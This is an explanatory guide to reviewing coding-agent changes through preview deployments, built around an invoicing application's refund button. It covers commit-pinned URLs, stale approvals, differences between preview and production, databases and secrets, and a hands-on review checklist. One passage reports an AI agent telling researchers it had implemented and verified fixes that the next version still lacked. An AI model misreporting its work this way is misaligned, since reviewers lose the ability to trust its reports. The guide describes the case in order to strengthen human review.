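# What human review of agent-built web applications through preview deployments can and cannot catch

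## What a preview deployment is and what its reviewer has to decide

A preview deployment is a temporary running copy of a web application. A hosting service builds it from a proposed code change and serves it at its own address, the preview URL, where people can use the changed application while customers continue using the old one. *Environments*, a guide by the hosting company Vercel, places the preview between the developer's own machine and production, the live version that customers use. Laravel, which hosts applications written in its own web framework, by default shuts a preview down while it is idle and removes it once the team merges or closes the proposed change.

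Programmers used previews to show each other unfinished work before AI systems wrote much of it. Previews matter more now because of coding agents, AI systems that edit a codebase, run commands and submit the result with little step-by-step direction. Nelle and Robbins report in *Cursor agents can now control their own computers* that agents make more than 30% of the changes merged at their own company, the code-editor maker Cursor. That figure comes from a product announcement, but others describe the same shift. Evidence's *Deploy Previews*, by a maker of reporting software, says preview links are increasingly "the first time any human will lay eyes on the proposed changes". A person who writes a change has normally run it before anyone else looks. An agent may have run its change too, but whoever opens the preview may be the first human to see whether it works. How much they find out depends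 on what they are trying to decide and what they can see besides the page.

### One change, from request to merge

Suppose a small company runs an invoicing application. Its users send invoices, their clients pay by card, and the application marks each invoice as paid. Users keep asking for a way to refund clients, so the company's product owner, who decides what the application should do, writes to a coding agent: "Add a refund button to paid invoices. It should return the client's money and mark the invoice as refunded."

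The agent has to change three parts of the application. The front end, which is the code that runs in the user's browser and draws the pages, needs a button. The back end, which is the code that runs on the company's servers, needs a routine that receives the refund request and instructs the payment provider to send the money back. The database, which keeps the application's records between visits, needs a place in each invoice to note the refund. This division is usual. According to MDN's *Introduction to the server side*, most large websites run server-side code that pulls data out of a database and sends it to the browser. A reviewer looking at the invoice page sees the front end directly and the other two parts only through their effects.

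When the agent has finished editing, it makes a commit, a recorded state of the code with a hash, which is a string of characters computed from the commit's contents and history. It puts the commit on a branch, a line of work separate from the main code, and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge commits into the main code, where review takes place. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, a pull request on GitHub, a widely used code-hosting site, includes a conversation, the list of commits, the results of automated checks, the changed files, and a box that summarises whether anything still blocks merging. The changed files appear as a diff, a line-by-line comparison of the code before and after.

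Opening the pull request starts two automatic processes. The hosting service runs a build, which turns the source code into something a server can run. A successful build shows that the pieces fit together, but not that refunds work. Netlify, another hosting company, shows the progress of the build as a status on the pull request and, if the team has notifications on, adds a comment with the link once the preview is ready. A preview link may stay fixed to one commit or follow the branch as it changes. Meanwhile, another service runs the test suite, a set of programs that run parts of the application and compare the results with expected ones. One test might ask the back end to refund an £80 invoice and then check that the database records it. Developers call these automatic builds and tests continuous integration, or CI.

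Tests do not always start automatically. They are commonly run by scripts called workflows. When GitHub's own coding agent makes a change, workflows wait by default until a person has inspected the change and pressed a button, according to GitHub's guide *Review output from Copilot*. The wait is a security measure, because workflows can have access to secrets, but a team can turn it off. When it is on, a pull request may show no failing tests because none have run.

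Finally, someone approves the pull request and merges it into the production branch, which under Vercel's default settings releases the change to customers. Capy's *Vercel*, part of the documentation for another agent product, describes the sequence in four steps: the agent runs the application to check its work while coding, it opens a pull request, Vercel deploys a preview, and a person reviews the code and the preview side by side.

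Some products shorten the end of this sequence. With v0, Vercel's application-building agent, the user looks at the preview and the CI status and then selects Publish. According to v0's *GitHub*, the agent then opens a pull request, if the branch has none yet, and merges it. The repository's rules still apply, so a team can block the merge until a person has reviewed it. Netlify also supports projects with no connected code repository. In these projects, a person with publishing permission presses a button to make the agent's work live without a pull request, and can judge the work only from the preview and a tab that shows the changed files.

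### Three questions behind one approval

GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* reduces a reviewer's verdict to approving or requesting changes, with a summary comment. But a reviewer who approves the refund button may be answering any of three questions, and the evidence needed to answer one can be nearly useless for another.

*Is this what we asked for?* The reviewer compares the result with the intention behind the request, which the request may have stated badly. For example, the product owner may have wanted partial refunds as well and forgotten to write it down, or perhaps the button should not appear on invoices that a client paid by bank transfer. The running copy is the best evidence because it shows the agent's interpretation to the person who had the intention. The diff contains the same interpretation, but most product owners cannot read it. Passing tests help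 little because whoever wrote them, often the agent itself, worked from the same interpretation that the code implements.

The reviewer has to decide whether the change works, meaning that refunds happen every time they should and in the right amount. The running copy shows this only for the paths the reviewer tries. Test results cover only the cases someone thought to write down, though the tests can be repeated hundreds of times. The diff is the only one of these three kinds of evidence in which a reader might notice a case that nobody tried, such as an invoice that a client paid in two instalments, but noticing it takes skill and time.

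*Is it safe to release?* The reviewer has to judge how the change will behave with real money, real records and people who use the page in ways its designer didn't expect. The back end has to refuse a refund request from anyone who isn't authorized to make it, whether or not their page shows a refund button. The company also needs to know whether it could undo the database change if something went wrong. Much of the evidence on these points is in the diff and in tests written to check them, and one person clicking through a preview with a test account will see little of it.

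The answers to these questions can differ in any combination. A refund button may do what the product owner had in mind and work on every invoice she tries, but also let any user of the application refund any other user's invoices. Or it may work correctly and be secure, but return the money as credit towards the next invoice, which nobody wanted. Adalo's *Preview and publish*, the instructions for an agent that builds web and phone applications, makes one of these distinctions: "Do not treat a successful preview as approval for a production release."

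*Software Engineering at Google*, a book that Abseil hosts online, says that a change at Google needs approval for three separate aspects, among them correctness and comprehension. These aspects differ from the questions above, and in practice one "looks good to me" is often enough for the general review. Still, separating them forces people to know what they are approving, which a bare preview link does not do.

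### Who does the reviewing

An engineer can use all the evidence, and usually starts with the code. GitHub recommends reviewing a pull request one file at a time, commenting on particular changes and marking each file as viewed. But Google's guide for code reviewers, in a copy hosted by Advinans, says it is hard to understand how some changes will affect a user "when you're just reading the code". For interface changes, it suggests that reviewers try the change themselves or ask the developer for a demonstration. A preview lets them try it by opening a link, so they have little excuse to skip this step.

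Product owners and designers review the change by using the application. *LangSmith Preview Builds* (Moreira, 2026) describes a version of this arrangement in which the software under review is itself an AI agent. Product managers check the experience of using it, subject specialists check its terminology and whether it follows policy, and quality-assurance staff try cases that have failed before. Discussion of the code stays in the pull request. An AI agent is unusual software because much of what it does becomes clear only when it runs. The same division of labour would still suit the invoicing company well enough, because its product owner knows far better than its engineer what users meant by "refund".

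Some reviewers have only the preview. According to *Agent Runners*, Netlify's page for its agent service, users don't need to know how to code. They describe a change in plain language and get back a working copy of the application with the change applied. An illustration on the same page shows a team's settings in which a non-programmer's pull request waits for a developer to approve it, which is sensible but optional. On a project without a connected repository, one person with publishing permission can request a change, judge it and release it. Even if the changed files are a click away, they don't help someone who cannot read them, and that person has to answer all three questions from what the page does when they use it.

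GitHub partly limits this concentration. In repositories that require approvals, it does not count the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the change, so another reviewer has to approve it. The rule does not apply to repositories that require no approvals, and it cannot ensure that the second reviewer reads the change. GitHub also lets teams configure its automated code reviewer to leave approving reviews, so a reviewer need not be human.

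At the invoicing company, the comment with the preview link has appeared on the pull request. The product owner, who doesn't read code, has the preview open. The company's only engineer has the diff and test results as well as the preview, but also has six other pull requests waiting.

### How agent products present the preview

Companies that sell coding agents tell their customers to rely on the preview, in some cases as the main check. The documentation for Cyrus, an agent that submits its work as pull requests, describes deploy previews as "the primary way to review Cyrus's changes end-to-end". It recommends opening the preview "rather than only reading diffs", so the preview seems meant to supplement code review, not replace it. Lovable, whose users mostly build by chatting with the agent, calls the preview the place "where you check Lovable's work" and advises them to click every button,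 submit their forms and try the paths that their own users will take. Lovable can also have a program do the clicking. Adalo calls the preview the main place to verify its agent's work, but warns in the same document against treating a successful preview as approval to release.

Cursor goes further by providing evidence that takes less effort to review. Its cloud agents run the application themselves and, according to Cursor's *Capabilities*, attach screenshots, videos and logs to the pull request. Cursor's *Cloud Agents with Computer Use* says the recordings are meant to let people validate the work "before diving into the diff", and a heading in Cursor's *The next level of autonomy* reads "Demos over diffs". Reviewers can also take over the agent's remote desktop and use the application there. If they only watch the video, they see only the path that the agent chose to record, whereas a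 person using a preview can try other actions, such as pressing a button twice.

A screenshot leaves out even more. Since March 2026, each completed agent run has included a screenshot of the preview, according to Netlify's *Deploy Preview screenshots in agent runs* (2026), so that users can see the result without opening the preview. The screenshot shows the project's main page, or a sign-in page if the project is password-protected. The refund button is on the page of a paid invoice, so the screenshot would look the same whether the agent had built the button well, badly or not at all.

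All of this is vendors' advice about their own products. It is good evidence of how these companies expect people to review an agent's work, but it offers little evidence of how well that review works. Cyrus, for instance, recommends the preview as "the fastest way to catch issues before they reach production" but doesn't report how many issues were caught or missed.

### Misses and false alarms

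The miss rate is the share of real defects that a review or check fails to report. A false alarm is a report of a defect where none exists.

Suppose the invoicing company tracks how its reviewer judges 100 of the agent's changes from their previews. Of these changes, 20 contain one real defect each and 80 are sound. The reviewer flags 18 changes as faulty, of which 12 are defective and 6 are sound. The other 8 defective changes go through, so the miss rate is 8 out of 20, or 40%. The 6 false alarms are 7.5% of the 80 sound changes, or a third of the reviewer's 18 flags. A false-alarm rate could refer to either percentage, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the denominator.

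The same review will probably look better to the reviewers than 40% suggests, because 74 of the 82 changes they approved, about 90%, were fine. They can't tell the other eight from the rest at the time of approval, and the company learns of them only when a user complains or somebody looks for them. It discovers false alarms much sooner, because an engineer investigates each one and finds nothing.

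A reviewer can easily improve either figure alone. Approving everything would avoid false alarms but miss all twenty defects, and the reviewer could catch them all by rejecting everything, which would also hold up eighty good changes. The company has to decide how many false alarms it will accept to avoid a miss, and that depends on how much harm each would do for a given change. For the refund button, a false alarm means another agent run and takes up some of the engineer's afternoon, while a miss could mean refunding the same client twice.

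## Tying the preview to the commit and knowing how it differs from production

The invoicing company's product owner is reviewing a preview of one version of the code, and the company may merge a different one. She can largely rule this out by checking which commit the preview serves. The preview's data and settings also differ from those customers will use. She can reduce these differences but not eliminate them, so she needs to know which problems a successful test could miss.

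### Fixed and moving addresses

A hosting service usually gives a build two addresses. A commit URL always serves the build of one commit, while a branch URL moves to the newest build of the branch. According to Vercel's *Accessing Deployments through Generated URLs*, its commit URLs contain nine random letters and digits, and its branch URLs contain the branch's name instead. In the pull request, the "View deployment" button opens the commit URL, but the "Visit Preview" button in the comment opens the branch URL, so the build a reviewer reaches from the comment can change while she works.

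Netlify gives each pull request a preview address based on its number, so pull request 42 gets an address that starts with "deploy-preview-42". Each build also has a permalink, which starts with the build's own ID and never changes. The numbered address switches to a new build only after that build succeeds. If the agent's latest commit fails to build, the numbered address presumably keeps serving the previous commit, with no sign on the page that it is out of date.

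Cloudflare Pages, Cloudflare's website-hosting service, uses a random string for the fixed address and the branch's name for the moving one. One passage in Cloudflare's *Preview deployments* says that later commits to the branch keep updating the fixed address, but another says that each deployment gets its own address and that the older ones stay reachable. The second passage is more detailed and matches how the other services work. A team can check by pushing two commits and reopening the first address.

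None of these addresses contains the commit's hash, so the reviewer can't tell from the address alone which commit she is testing. If an older commit finishes building after a newer one, a hosting service could also accidentally point the branch URL back to the older build. Forge, a code-hosting service that builds its own previews, prevents this by comparing each finished build with the pull request's latest commit before updating the URL.

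### Three commits and one approval

Suppose the agent pushes commit A, which contains the refund button and the routine behind it. The engineer notices in the diff that pressing the button twice would refund the client twice. The agent pushes commit B, which checks whether the invoice already has a refund before issuing one. The branch URL now serves B. The product owner opens it, refunds an £80 test invoice, presses the button again and sees that no second refund goes out.

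While she is testing, an automated style check fails and the agent pushes commit C to fix it. C rearranges the refund routine and accidentally moves its check so that it runs after the instruction to the payment provider. The product owner approves what she saw, and the engineer merges the branch, which now ends in C. Nobody has used the code that customers get, and it can refund a client twice. If someone reopens the branch URL to find out what she approved, they will see C.

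Part of her test may also have run against C. Her browser keeps the front end it loaded from B, but once the branch URL points to C, the browser's next request can reach C's back end. Netlify's skew protection sends each browser's requests to the version it started with. According to Netlify's *Deploy overview*, this works only in production, and previews always serve the latest build.

The first remedy is to open the commit URL, which keeps serving B even after the agent pushes new commits. The reviewer then has to check that B is still the commit under review. *Review a Preview deployment*, a lesson in a course on deploying from Git, tells the reviewer to compare the hash on the hosting service's deployment page with the hash of the pull request's latest commit. If they differ, she has an old build open. It also recommends including the hash, the commit URL, the pages tested and any known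 differences from production in the review comment, so that someone else can repeat the test. For the refund button, the comment might read: "I reviewed b71e04c at its commit URL. I refunded the £80 test invoice and pressed the button again, and there was no second refund. The preview uses the payment provider's test mode."

That comment makes the mistake easy to trace, but it doesn't stop anyone from merging C. To stop that, a new push has to void the earlier approval. Teams can have GitHub automatically dismiss stale approvals, meaning those given before the code changed. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, GitHub records the diff at the moment of approval and dismisses the approval if that diff later changes, even if merging another pull request caused the change. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, recommends the setting in *Default Branch Should Require New Code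 Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* because someone could otherwise add buggy or malicious code between approval and merge. Even without an attacker, an agent that responds to every comment and failed check with another commit will change code after approval.

Approval rules have also had less obvious gaps. Before 2023, a person could prepare a merge on their own machine, add unreviewed changes and push the result. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) announced that, on branches with these protections, a merge prepared locally must match the one GitHub would have made. GitHub also stopped combining approvals from separate pull requests that pointed to the same commit.

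A team can instead require approval of the latest push from someone other than the person who made it. GitHub then leaves older approvals in place. This is less work, but the engineer could approve C from the diff while the product owner's approval of B still counted. Neither setting affects an approval she gives outside GitHub, so if she writes "looks good" in the company chat, she has to withdraw it herself.

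Even if the company merges exactly the commit that she tested, production will normally run a new build of it. Vercel's *Promoting a preview deployment to production* explains that promoting a preview starts a complete rebuild from the same source code with production's settings. The result can differ from the preview if, for example, the build installs a different version of a library. Netlify also lets teams set different build commands for production and branch builds.

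A team can avoid releasing an untested build by testing the production build before customers see it. According to Vercel's *Promoting Deployments*, a team can turn off the setting that automatically assigns the public domain to a new production build. The build then stays off the public domain until someone promotes it, and promotion doesn't trigger a rebuild. But this staged build uses production's settings, so pressing the refund button could move real money. To test refunds, the engineer could pay a £1 invoice with his own card and then refund it.

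If the company doesn't stage the build, someone should test the rebuilt application right after release. Vercel recommends checking the error logs and confirming that the site responds. Clean logs don't show that a deployment is safe, though. Commit C would refund a client twice without producing an error, so Vercel's guide goes too far when it says that if the preview's logs are clean "the deployment is safe to promote".

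### The branch alone or merged with main

Merging combines the agent's branch with whatever the team has added to the main branch since the agent started. A preview can show the agent's branch alone or the merged result, and hosting services don't always make clear which one they build.

Vercel's automatic previews build the latest commit on the pull request's branch, without merging it with main, according to a reply to Sudheer (2025), *Does Vercel's auto preview build + deploys use the head PR commit*, on Vercel's own forum. The reply adds that GitHub Actions, the service that runs GitHub workflows, uses a trial merge of the branch with main by default. The preview and the test results on one pull request can therefore come from different code. A team can make them match by setting the workflow to use the branch's latest commit.

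The evidence is mixed on whether a Netlify preview shows the branch alone or the branch merged with main. A reply to carolynvs in the forum thread *Rebuild pull request deploy preview?* says that Netlify builds the commits people push and doesn't update previews when main changes. A build log posted by cariad (2021) fits this, since it shows Netlify trying to fetch the head of the pull request, which is the latest commit on the branch. But carolynvs had rebuilt a preview by hand and seen the merged result, and a reply in another thread, *Triggering a preview build via a webhook*, says that a preview builds the pull request, "which isn't always exactly the same as the branch". A team using Netlify can check by merging a visible change into main, rebuilding an open preview and looking for the change.

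Cloudflare says that the moving address in Pages follows the latest commit of the branch. This suggests that Pages builds the branch alone, although Cloudflare doesn't mention merging in the documentation.

A preview built from the branch alone hides incompatibilities with recent work. Suppose the database stores the price of an £80 invoice as 80, and the agent's refund routine multiplies it by 100 because the payment provider expects pence. A colleague then merges a change that stores all prices in pence, so the invoice's price becomes 8,000. The two changes are in different files, so they merge without a conflict. After the merge, the routine requests a refund of £8,000, which the provider will presumably reject, so refunds that worked in the preview now fail. GitHub (2016) gave incompatible changes of this kind, which cause no merge conflict, as the reason for requiring branches to be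 up to date before merging.

A merged build would expose this problem, but if a refund fails in it, the reviewer can't immediately tell whether the agent or the colleague caused the failure. The build can also be out of date. According to GitHub's *Changes to test merge commit generation for pull requests* (2026), GitHub makes a new trial merge when someone pushes to the branch, when the merge base (the last commit the branch shares with main) changes, or when the existing trial merge is more than 12 hours old. A merged build from this afternoon may therefore lack a change that a colleague merged at lunchtime. The trial merge also has its own hash, which won't match that of the branch's latest commit.

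The team can bring the branch up to date with main just before the final review, so that both kinds of build contain the same code. The update creates another commit, which needs its own preview and approval. If main changes often, the team may have to repeat the process several times. A merge queue avoids that work by automatically testing each pull request against the newest main before merging it. However, no person uses the combined version before release.

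### Where the preview and production differ

Once the reviewer has the right commit open, she still has to consider everything the commit does not contain, which depends partly on how the team builds its previews. Signadot's *Per-PR Preview URLs, Explained* describes two designs for applications made of many separate services. The first copies the whole system for every pull request, which keeps previews from interfering with each other, but twenty open pull requests on a system of thirty services would need 600 containers (the isolated packages in which the services run). The second runs only the changed services and sends the reviewer's other requests to a shared system, which keeps the surrounding services current. Signadot sells the second design but recommends the first for small systems, and the invoicing application is small.

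Even a full copy needs its own environment variables, the named settings that a hosting service supplies to an application from outside its code. Suppose the refund routine reads the payment provider's key from a variable that the engineer set only for previews. Every test in the preview passes, but the first refund in production fails. Passing in the preview can't show that production has the right value, or any value. *Preview environments as agent sandboxes*, an article by the hosting company Render, lists missing or incorrect variables among the errors that agents commonly introduce. A preview will catch a missing variable if it is missing there too.

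Feature flags, which turn a feature on for some users without a new release, cause a similar problem. If the refund feature is on in the preview, a passing review doesn't show that it is on in production, or that the invoice page still works for customers who don't have it.

Sign-in often breaks in previews for a reason unrelated to the change under review. When a user signs in through Google or GitHub, that service sends the browser back to a callback address. Forge notes that Google requires the application's owner to register the exact address and that a GitHub sign-in application has a single callback address. Each push creates a new commit URL, so sign-in may fail at the address that best identifies the code. Teams can send sign-in through one fixed address or give reviewers a test account. A successful check with a test account doesn't show that real users can sign in or that they will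 have the same permissions.

The preview should use the payment provider's test mode, in which no money moves. A successful refund then shows that the test system accepts the application's request, but not that the company's live account is allowed to issue refunds or that the money reaches the client. Payment providers also report results through webhooks, messages sent to an address the company has registered. If the company has registered only production's address, the preview never receives them, and its invoice may stay "pending" even though the code is correct. Similarly, a test inbox shows the wording of the refund notice but not whether clients' mail servers will deliver it.

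Scheduled jobs are easy to forget. Every night, the invoicing application emails a reminder about each unpaid invoice. If the agent's change makes a refunded invoice count as unpaid, the client will receive a reminder to pay money the company has just returned. A ten-minute test won't reveal this, and a preview that shuts down while idle may not run the job at all. *Review a Preview deployment* advises reviewers to test scheduled tasks, webhooks and calls to outside services whenever a change touches them. But the agent changed only the records the reminder job reads, not the job itself, so the reviewer would have to think of testing it herself.

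A new preview usually starts with empty caches, which are stored copies of data or pages that the application can reuse. A test on a freshly loaded preview therefore can't show whether a cached invoice keeps offering a refund after someone has issued it. It also can't show how old pages behave with the new back end. On the day of the release, some customers will still have yesterday's invoice page open, and Netlify describes how a request from an old page can fail because the new back end no longer accepts a field that the page sends.

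Previews also get less traffic than production, and Render advises teams to save money by running them on smaller machines with fewer copies of the application. That is sensible, but it can hide bugs. Suppose the agent's code prevents double refunds by keeping a list of refunds in progress in the server's memory. With one copy, the server finds the first refund on the list and ignores a second press of the button. With three copies, the second press may reach a server that has a different list, and the client gets the money twice. A pass in a quiet preview with one copy doesn't show that refunds work when requests arrive together, or that the page will be fast enough on a busy day.

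### Empty, seeded, copied and shared databases

The contents of the database affect what the reviewer can try and what she learns about the agent's migration. A migration is a script that changes a database's structure and sometimes its records. The agent's migration adds a refund status to each invoice and fills it in for the existing ones.

| Preview database | What the reviewer can test | What a successful migration shows | What it leaves open |
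|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Records that she creates herself | The script runs when there are no invoices | How it handles existing records, how long it takes and whom it blocks |
| Seeded with samples | Cases that someone prepared | The script handles the samples, provided they were there before it ran | Unusual records that nobody prepared, and the time it takes on a full database |
| Copied from production | Real cases up to the date of the copy | The script handles those records, and roughly how long it takes on a similar machine | Its effect on customers who are using the database, and newer records |
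| Shared with other users | Whatever the shared records allow | The script worked on the shared records and has already changed them | How to undo it if the reviewer rejects the change |

Render creates an empty database for each preview and warns that a successful migration there shows only that the script applies cleanly, not how it handles production's data volume, simultaneous access by other users, or a multi-step upgrade. The empty database also has no paid invoice for the product owner to refund. She has to create and pay one first, so she may test the invoice and payment pages more than the new refund page.

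Sample records solve that problem only if the preview loads them before running the migration. Otherwise, the migration still runs on an empty database. If the agent writes the samples, they can have the same gaps as its code. For example, an agent that overlooked invoices paid in two instalments won't include one in its samples.

A migration script that finishes quickly on a small preview database can disrupt production. Suppose it fills in 2,000 invoices a second. Fifty sample invoices take no noticeable time, but production's 600,000 take five minutes, and clients can't pay during that time if the script locks the table. Testing on a full copy of production would reveal the five-minute run but not the blocked payments, because no clients use the copy. It would also expose clients' names and payment histories to unapproved code. The company can replace personal details first, but this may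 also remove the unusual records that make the copy useful.

A shared database is the riskiest choice, and a team may make it without realising. Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs back-end code, offers Version URLs for trying a version before release. Cloudflare says such a version uses the application's existing configuration and resources, not a separate environment. If those resources include the production database, a reviewer who presses "Refund" changes a real invoice. Cloudflare offers a separate feature, Previews, for testing a branch in isolation. Render warns that a migration run from within a preview can also alter a shared database if it uses that database's address written directly into the code.

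If the migration runs on a shared database, it changes the structure for everyone before the company has approved the change, and closing the pull request won't undo it. If the migration doesn't run, the new code looks for a refund status that doesn't exist, and the reviewer may reject a sound change. Vercel's instant rollback doesn't reverse a migration either. As Vercel describes it, the rollback points the public domain at an earlier build, so the old code would then run against the new structure.

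A seeded database with invoices paid by card, by bank transfer and in instalments would suit the product owner's review of the refund button. The engineer should separately test the migration on a copy of the production database with the personal details replaced, and doesn't need a preview to do so.

### Who can open the preview and what it can reach

Previews are often public. Vercel and Cloudflare Pages make their generated addresses publicly accessible by default. On Netlify, according to its *Compare preview options*, anyone with the address can open a preview unless the team protects it. Forge describes its preview addresses as "unlisted, not private", meaning that no public page lists them, but anyone who obtains one can use it.

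Some preview addresses are easy to guess. Someone who knows the name of a Netlify site can try "deploy-preview-1", then "deploy-preview-2". A Vercel branch URL consists of the names of the project, the branch and the team, so someone who knows the project and team could guess it if the branch has an ordinary name like "refund-button". Guessing a commit URL is much harder, because its nine letters and digits allow about 100 trillion combinations (36⁹, since domain names ignore capitals). But nobody has to guess an address they can read in a pull request, a chat or a support ticket, and if the repository is public, anyone can read the pull request comment that contains the link.

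Keeping a preview out of search results doesn't make it private. Cloudflare Pages and Netlify send a "noindex" instruction, which asks search engines to leave the page out of their results. Anyone who has the address can still open the page, and Netlify warns that it may still appear in search results. Owners can also overlook addresses that a service creates for them. According to Cloudflare's *Preview URLs now default to opt-in* (2025), people who had turned off the standard public address of a Workers application may not have realised that it was still reachable at a preview address. Cloudflare made preview addresses opt-in and turned them off for those applications.

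Commit URLs create a further risk because they last. Cloudflare says its fixed addresses "may always be visited in the future", which makes them good evidence of what a reviewer tested. But if a commit exposes clients' invoices, anyone with its address can still open that version after the problem is fixed, until someone deletes or protects the deployment. Forge limits this exposure by keeping automatic previews for only seven days.

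A team can put a password or its own sign-in page in front of its previews, or restrict them to the company network. A useful test, suggested by Signadot, is whether a product manager can open the link from the pull request without any setup. If she can't, the engineer will probably send her screenshots instead. Restricting access to previews also matters because the agent may have got the application's own access control wrong.

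Restricting who can open a preview doesn't limit what the agent's code can do inside it. Previews normally start automatically, so the code runs before anyone reads it. That code and the libraries it installs can read any secret in the preview's environment variables. The agent might leak a secret by accident, for example by printing all the settings on an error page while looking for a fault, or by putting the payment key into the front end, where every visitor's browser downloads it. If the payment key is live, a bug in the refund routine could also pay out real money during a test.

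The company therefore has to check which values its previews receive. Netlify lets teams set different values for production and previews, but if a team sets no preview value, the preview uses the general one. If an engineer stores the live payment key as a general value and never adds a test key for previews, every preview receives the live key. When Netlify doesn't recognise the author of a change to a private repository, it also holds the build until a team owner approves it. But it counts bots from GitHub's marketplace as recognised authors, so this check may not stop a coding agent that the company installed from there.

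Forge is much stricter. It gives automatic previews no secrets, blocks their requests to outside services, and refuses to build previews of applications that connect to production resources. This greatly limits the damage that bad code can do, but the product owner couldn't test a refund from start to finish because the preview couldn't contact a payment provider. A test key is a reasonable compromise for the invoicing company. Render lets teams substitute one for the production key in every preview, and someone who stole it could issue only pretend refunds.

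The company gives its previews a test key and a seeded database, and puts them behind a team sign-in page. The engineer checks the hash of the agent's latest commit, posts its commit URL on the pull request and asks the product owner to start again from that URL.

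## How to review a running preview, and the defects that using it reveals

The product owner has the latest commit open at its fixed address, with sample invoices in the database and the payment provider in test mode. She could press "Refund" once, see the invoice change to "Refunded" and approve. She would then know that one refund appeared to work, for one user on one screen. A fuller review might take her half an hour and has nine steps:

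1. Write down what the change must do before opening the page.
2. Complete the main task from start to finish.
3. Reload the page and check that the result is still there.
4. Look at other pages that show the same data.
5. Try empty, wrong, long and repeated input.
6. Sign in as a second user.
7. Narrow the screen, then repeat the task with the keyboard alone.
8. Read the browser's error messages and the list of requests it sent.
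9. Retest one older feature.

### Deciding what would count as a pass

An acceptance criterion is a statement, written before review, of behaviour that the reviewer must observe for the change to pass. The product owner writes five:

- When the account holder refunds an £80 invoice that a client paid by card, the invoice shows "Refunded" and still does after a reload.
- The payment provider's test record shows one £80 refund, however many times anyone presses the button.
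- The month's takings fall by £80.
- If a client paid in two instalments of £40, the refund returns both.
- The button doesn't appear on invoices that clients paid by bank transfer, and only the account holder sees it.

Her original request didn't mention instalments or bank transfers, so writing the list has already made her decide two things that the agent had to guess.

She writes it first because, once the page is open, it is easy to assume that whatever the page does is what it should do. *SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found AI agents making this mistake. It tested them on 200 real bugs from open-source web applications, telling them only which part of the application to examine and asking them to find and fix what was wrong. In one application, Focalboard, a project board shared with a colleague never appears in the colleague's sidebar. All four agents studied closely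 reached the empty sidebar, but only two treated it as a bug. GPT-6 Astra moved on without comment, and Claude Opus 5 decided that the sidebar was meant to be empty because the application's existing tests didn't expect it to change.

Across the whole benchmark, agents reached the faulty feature in 75.4% of runs but identified the faulty behaviour in 50.0%. Some never performed the action that triggers the bug, and others triggered the bug but didn't recognise it. A product owner knows her application better than these agents did, but she can also overlook a missing line in a sidebar if she doesn't know to expect one.

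Yao and colleagues' test for the Focalboard bug is a good model for a criterion. It passes only if the colleague's sidebar lists the board by name, so a successful share or sign-in isn't enough. If the sign-in fails, the tester reports a setup problem rather than a pass or a fail. Similarly, if the preview rejects the product owner's test card, she has learned nothing yet about refunds.

### Completing the task and checking that it lasted

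The second step is to go through the whole task as a user would, from the beginning. For the refund button, that means signing in, finding a paid invoice, pressing the button and confirming. The engineer is already signed in and opens the invoice from a link, so they skip signing in and finding the invoice.

A serious defect can get past a large set of automatic tests and still be obvious within a minute to anyone who tries to sign up. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 20 large software projects, including a team chat application modelled on Slack. Automatic checks covered the application's back end, including whether messages stayed in order and whether the application survived the crash of one of its servers. One attempt passed the back-end and protocol checks, but an AI agent that opened the application in a browser found that the registration window covered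 the page and users couldn't get past it. The researchers score such applications by the lower of the back-end and browser results, so passing the back-end checks couldn't make up for this defect. They present the case as an illustration and don't say how often it happened.

The product owner issues a refund and the page shows "Refunded". She reloads it, because a page can display a change that the server never stored. The change can survive a reload even if the application saved it only in the browser's own storage, where other users can't see it. She can check whether the server stored the refund by opening the invoice in a different browser.

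Next she looks for other places that show the same money: the invoice list, the client's statement and the monthly takings page. The list and the statement are right, but the takings page still shows £2,400 when it should have dropped to £2,320, and reloading doesn't change it. Her third criterion fails because the agent updated the invoice but not the total that depends on it.

Mancas and Mancas (2026), in *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database*, found the same kind of fault in an application for managing school trips. When they corrected a pupil's date of birth, the application did not update the pupil's age.

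### Input that the agent may not have expected

The refund window includes a box nobody requested, where the user can enter a reason. Agents often add such extras, and Mancas and Mancas recommend testing whether each one works and whether anyone wants it. The product owner tests the box by leaving it empty, then pasting in several pages of text, then typing a reason with an apostrophe and a pound sign. Each refund uses up an invoice, so the sample data has to include more than one invoice of each kind.

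She should also enter the same value in more than one way, because a rule may exist only in one control. In the school-trips application, the calendar control refused dates of birth before 2013, but a user could type in any date, even one in the future. Mancas and Mancas reported this to the agent, which replied that it had implemented and verified all their corrections. The next version still accepted the typed dates and gave a child born in the future an age of 0. The version after that refused them. The reviewer should therefore try each fix herself, even when the agent says it has verified it.

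Repeated input matters most here because, in the commit under review, the agent moved the check for an earlier refund while fixing a style error. The product owner presses "Refund" again on an invoice she has already refunded. The page shows a message that the invoice has already had a refund, which is what she would hope to see. But her second criterion refers to the payment provider's record, so she opens the provider's test dashboard and finds two refunds of £80. The application had sent the second refund before checking for the first. Some providers block refunds that exceed what the client paid, but this one doesn't. If her criterion had been "the page prevents a second refund", she would have passed the commit.

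Besides pressing a button twice, the reviewer can try to repeat a refund by opening the invoice in two tabs and refunding it from each, or by using the browser's back button after a refund and confirming again.

### A second user, a narrow screen and the keyboard

Some defects show up only when a second account is involved. The Focalboard bug takes nine steps and two accounts to see, and nothing looks wrong to the person who shares the board. To test with a second account, the product owner opens a private browser window, which keeps a separate sign-in, and signs in there as a bookkeeper. She refunds an invoice as the account holder and checks that the bookkeeper sees the new status but has no refund button. She then repeats the checks as a client. If the button appears for the wrong person, she can report the defect at once, though a missing button doesn't prove that the back end would refuse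 the request.

She then narrows the browser window to the width of a phone. Layouts often change at certain widths, so a page that works on a laptop can hide its controls on a smaller screen. In the invoicing application, the refund confirmation window becomes taller than the screen and doesn't scroll, so an account holder on a phone can't reach the "Confirm" button to issue a refund.

Back on the wide screen, she tests the page using only the keyboard. The Tab key should move to the refund button, the page should show which control is selected, Enter should open the confirmation window, and Escape should close it without issuing a refund. Some people can't use a mouse, so they can't use a button that the keyboard can't reach. The test also reveals controls that look like buttons but work only with a mouse, since developers can make any piece of text respond to a click without making it respond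 to a key.

### What the browser recorded

Every major desktop browser has developer tools, including a console that lists front-end errors and a network panel that lists each request and the server's response. The product owner reads these in step eight, but she has to open them before she starts and set them to keep their records when a page reloads. Otherwise the reload in step three may erase the evidence from step two.

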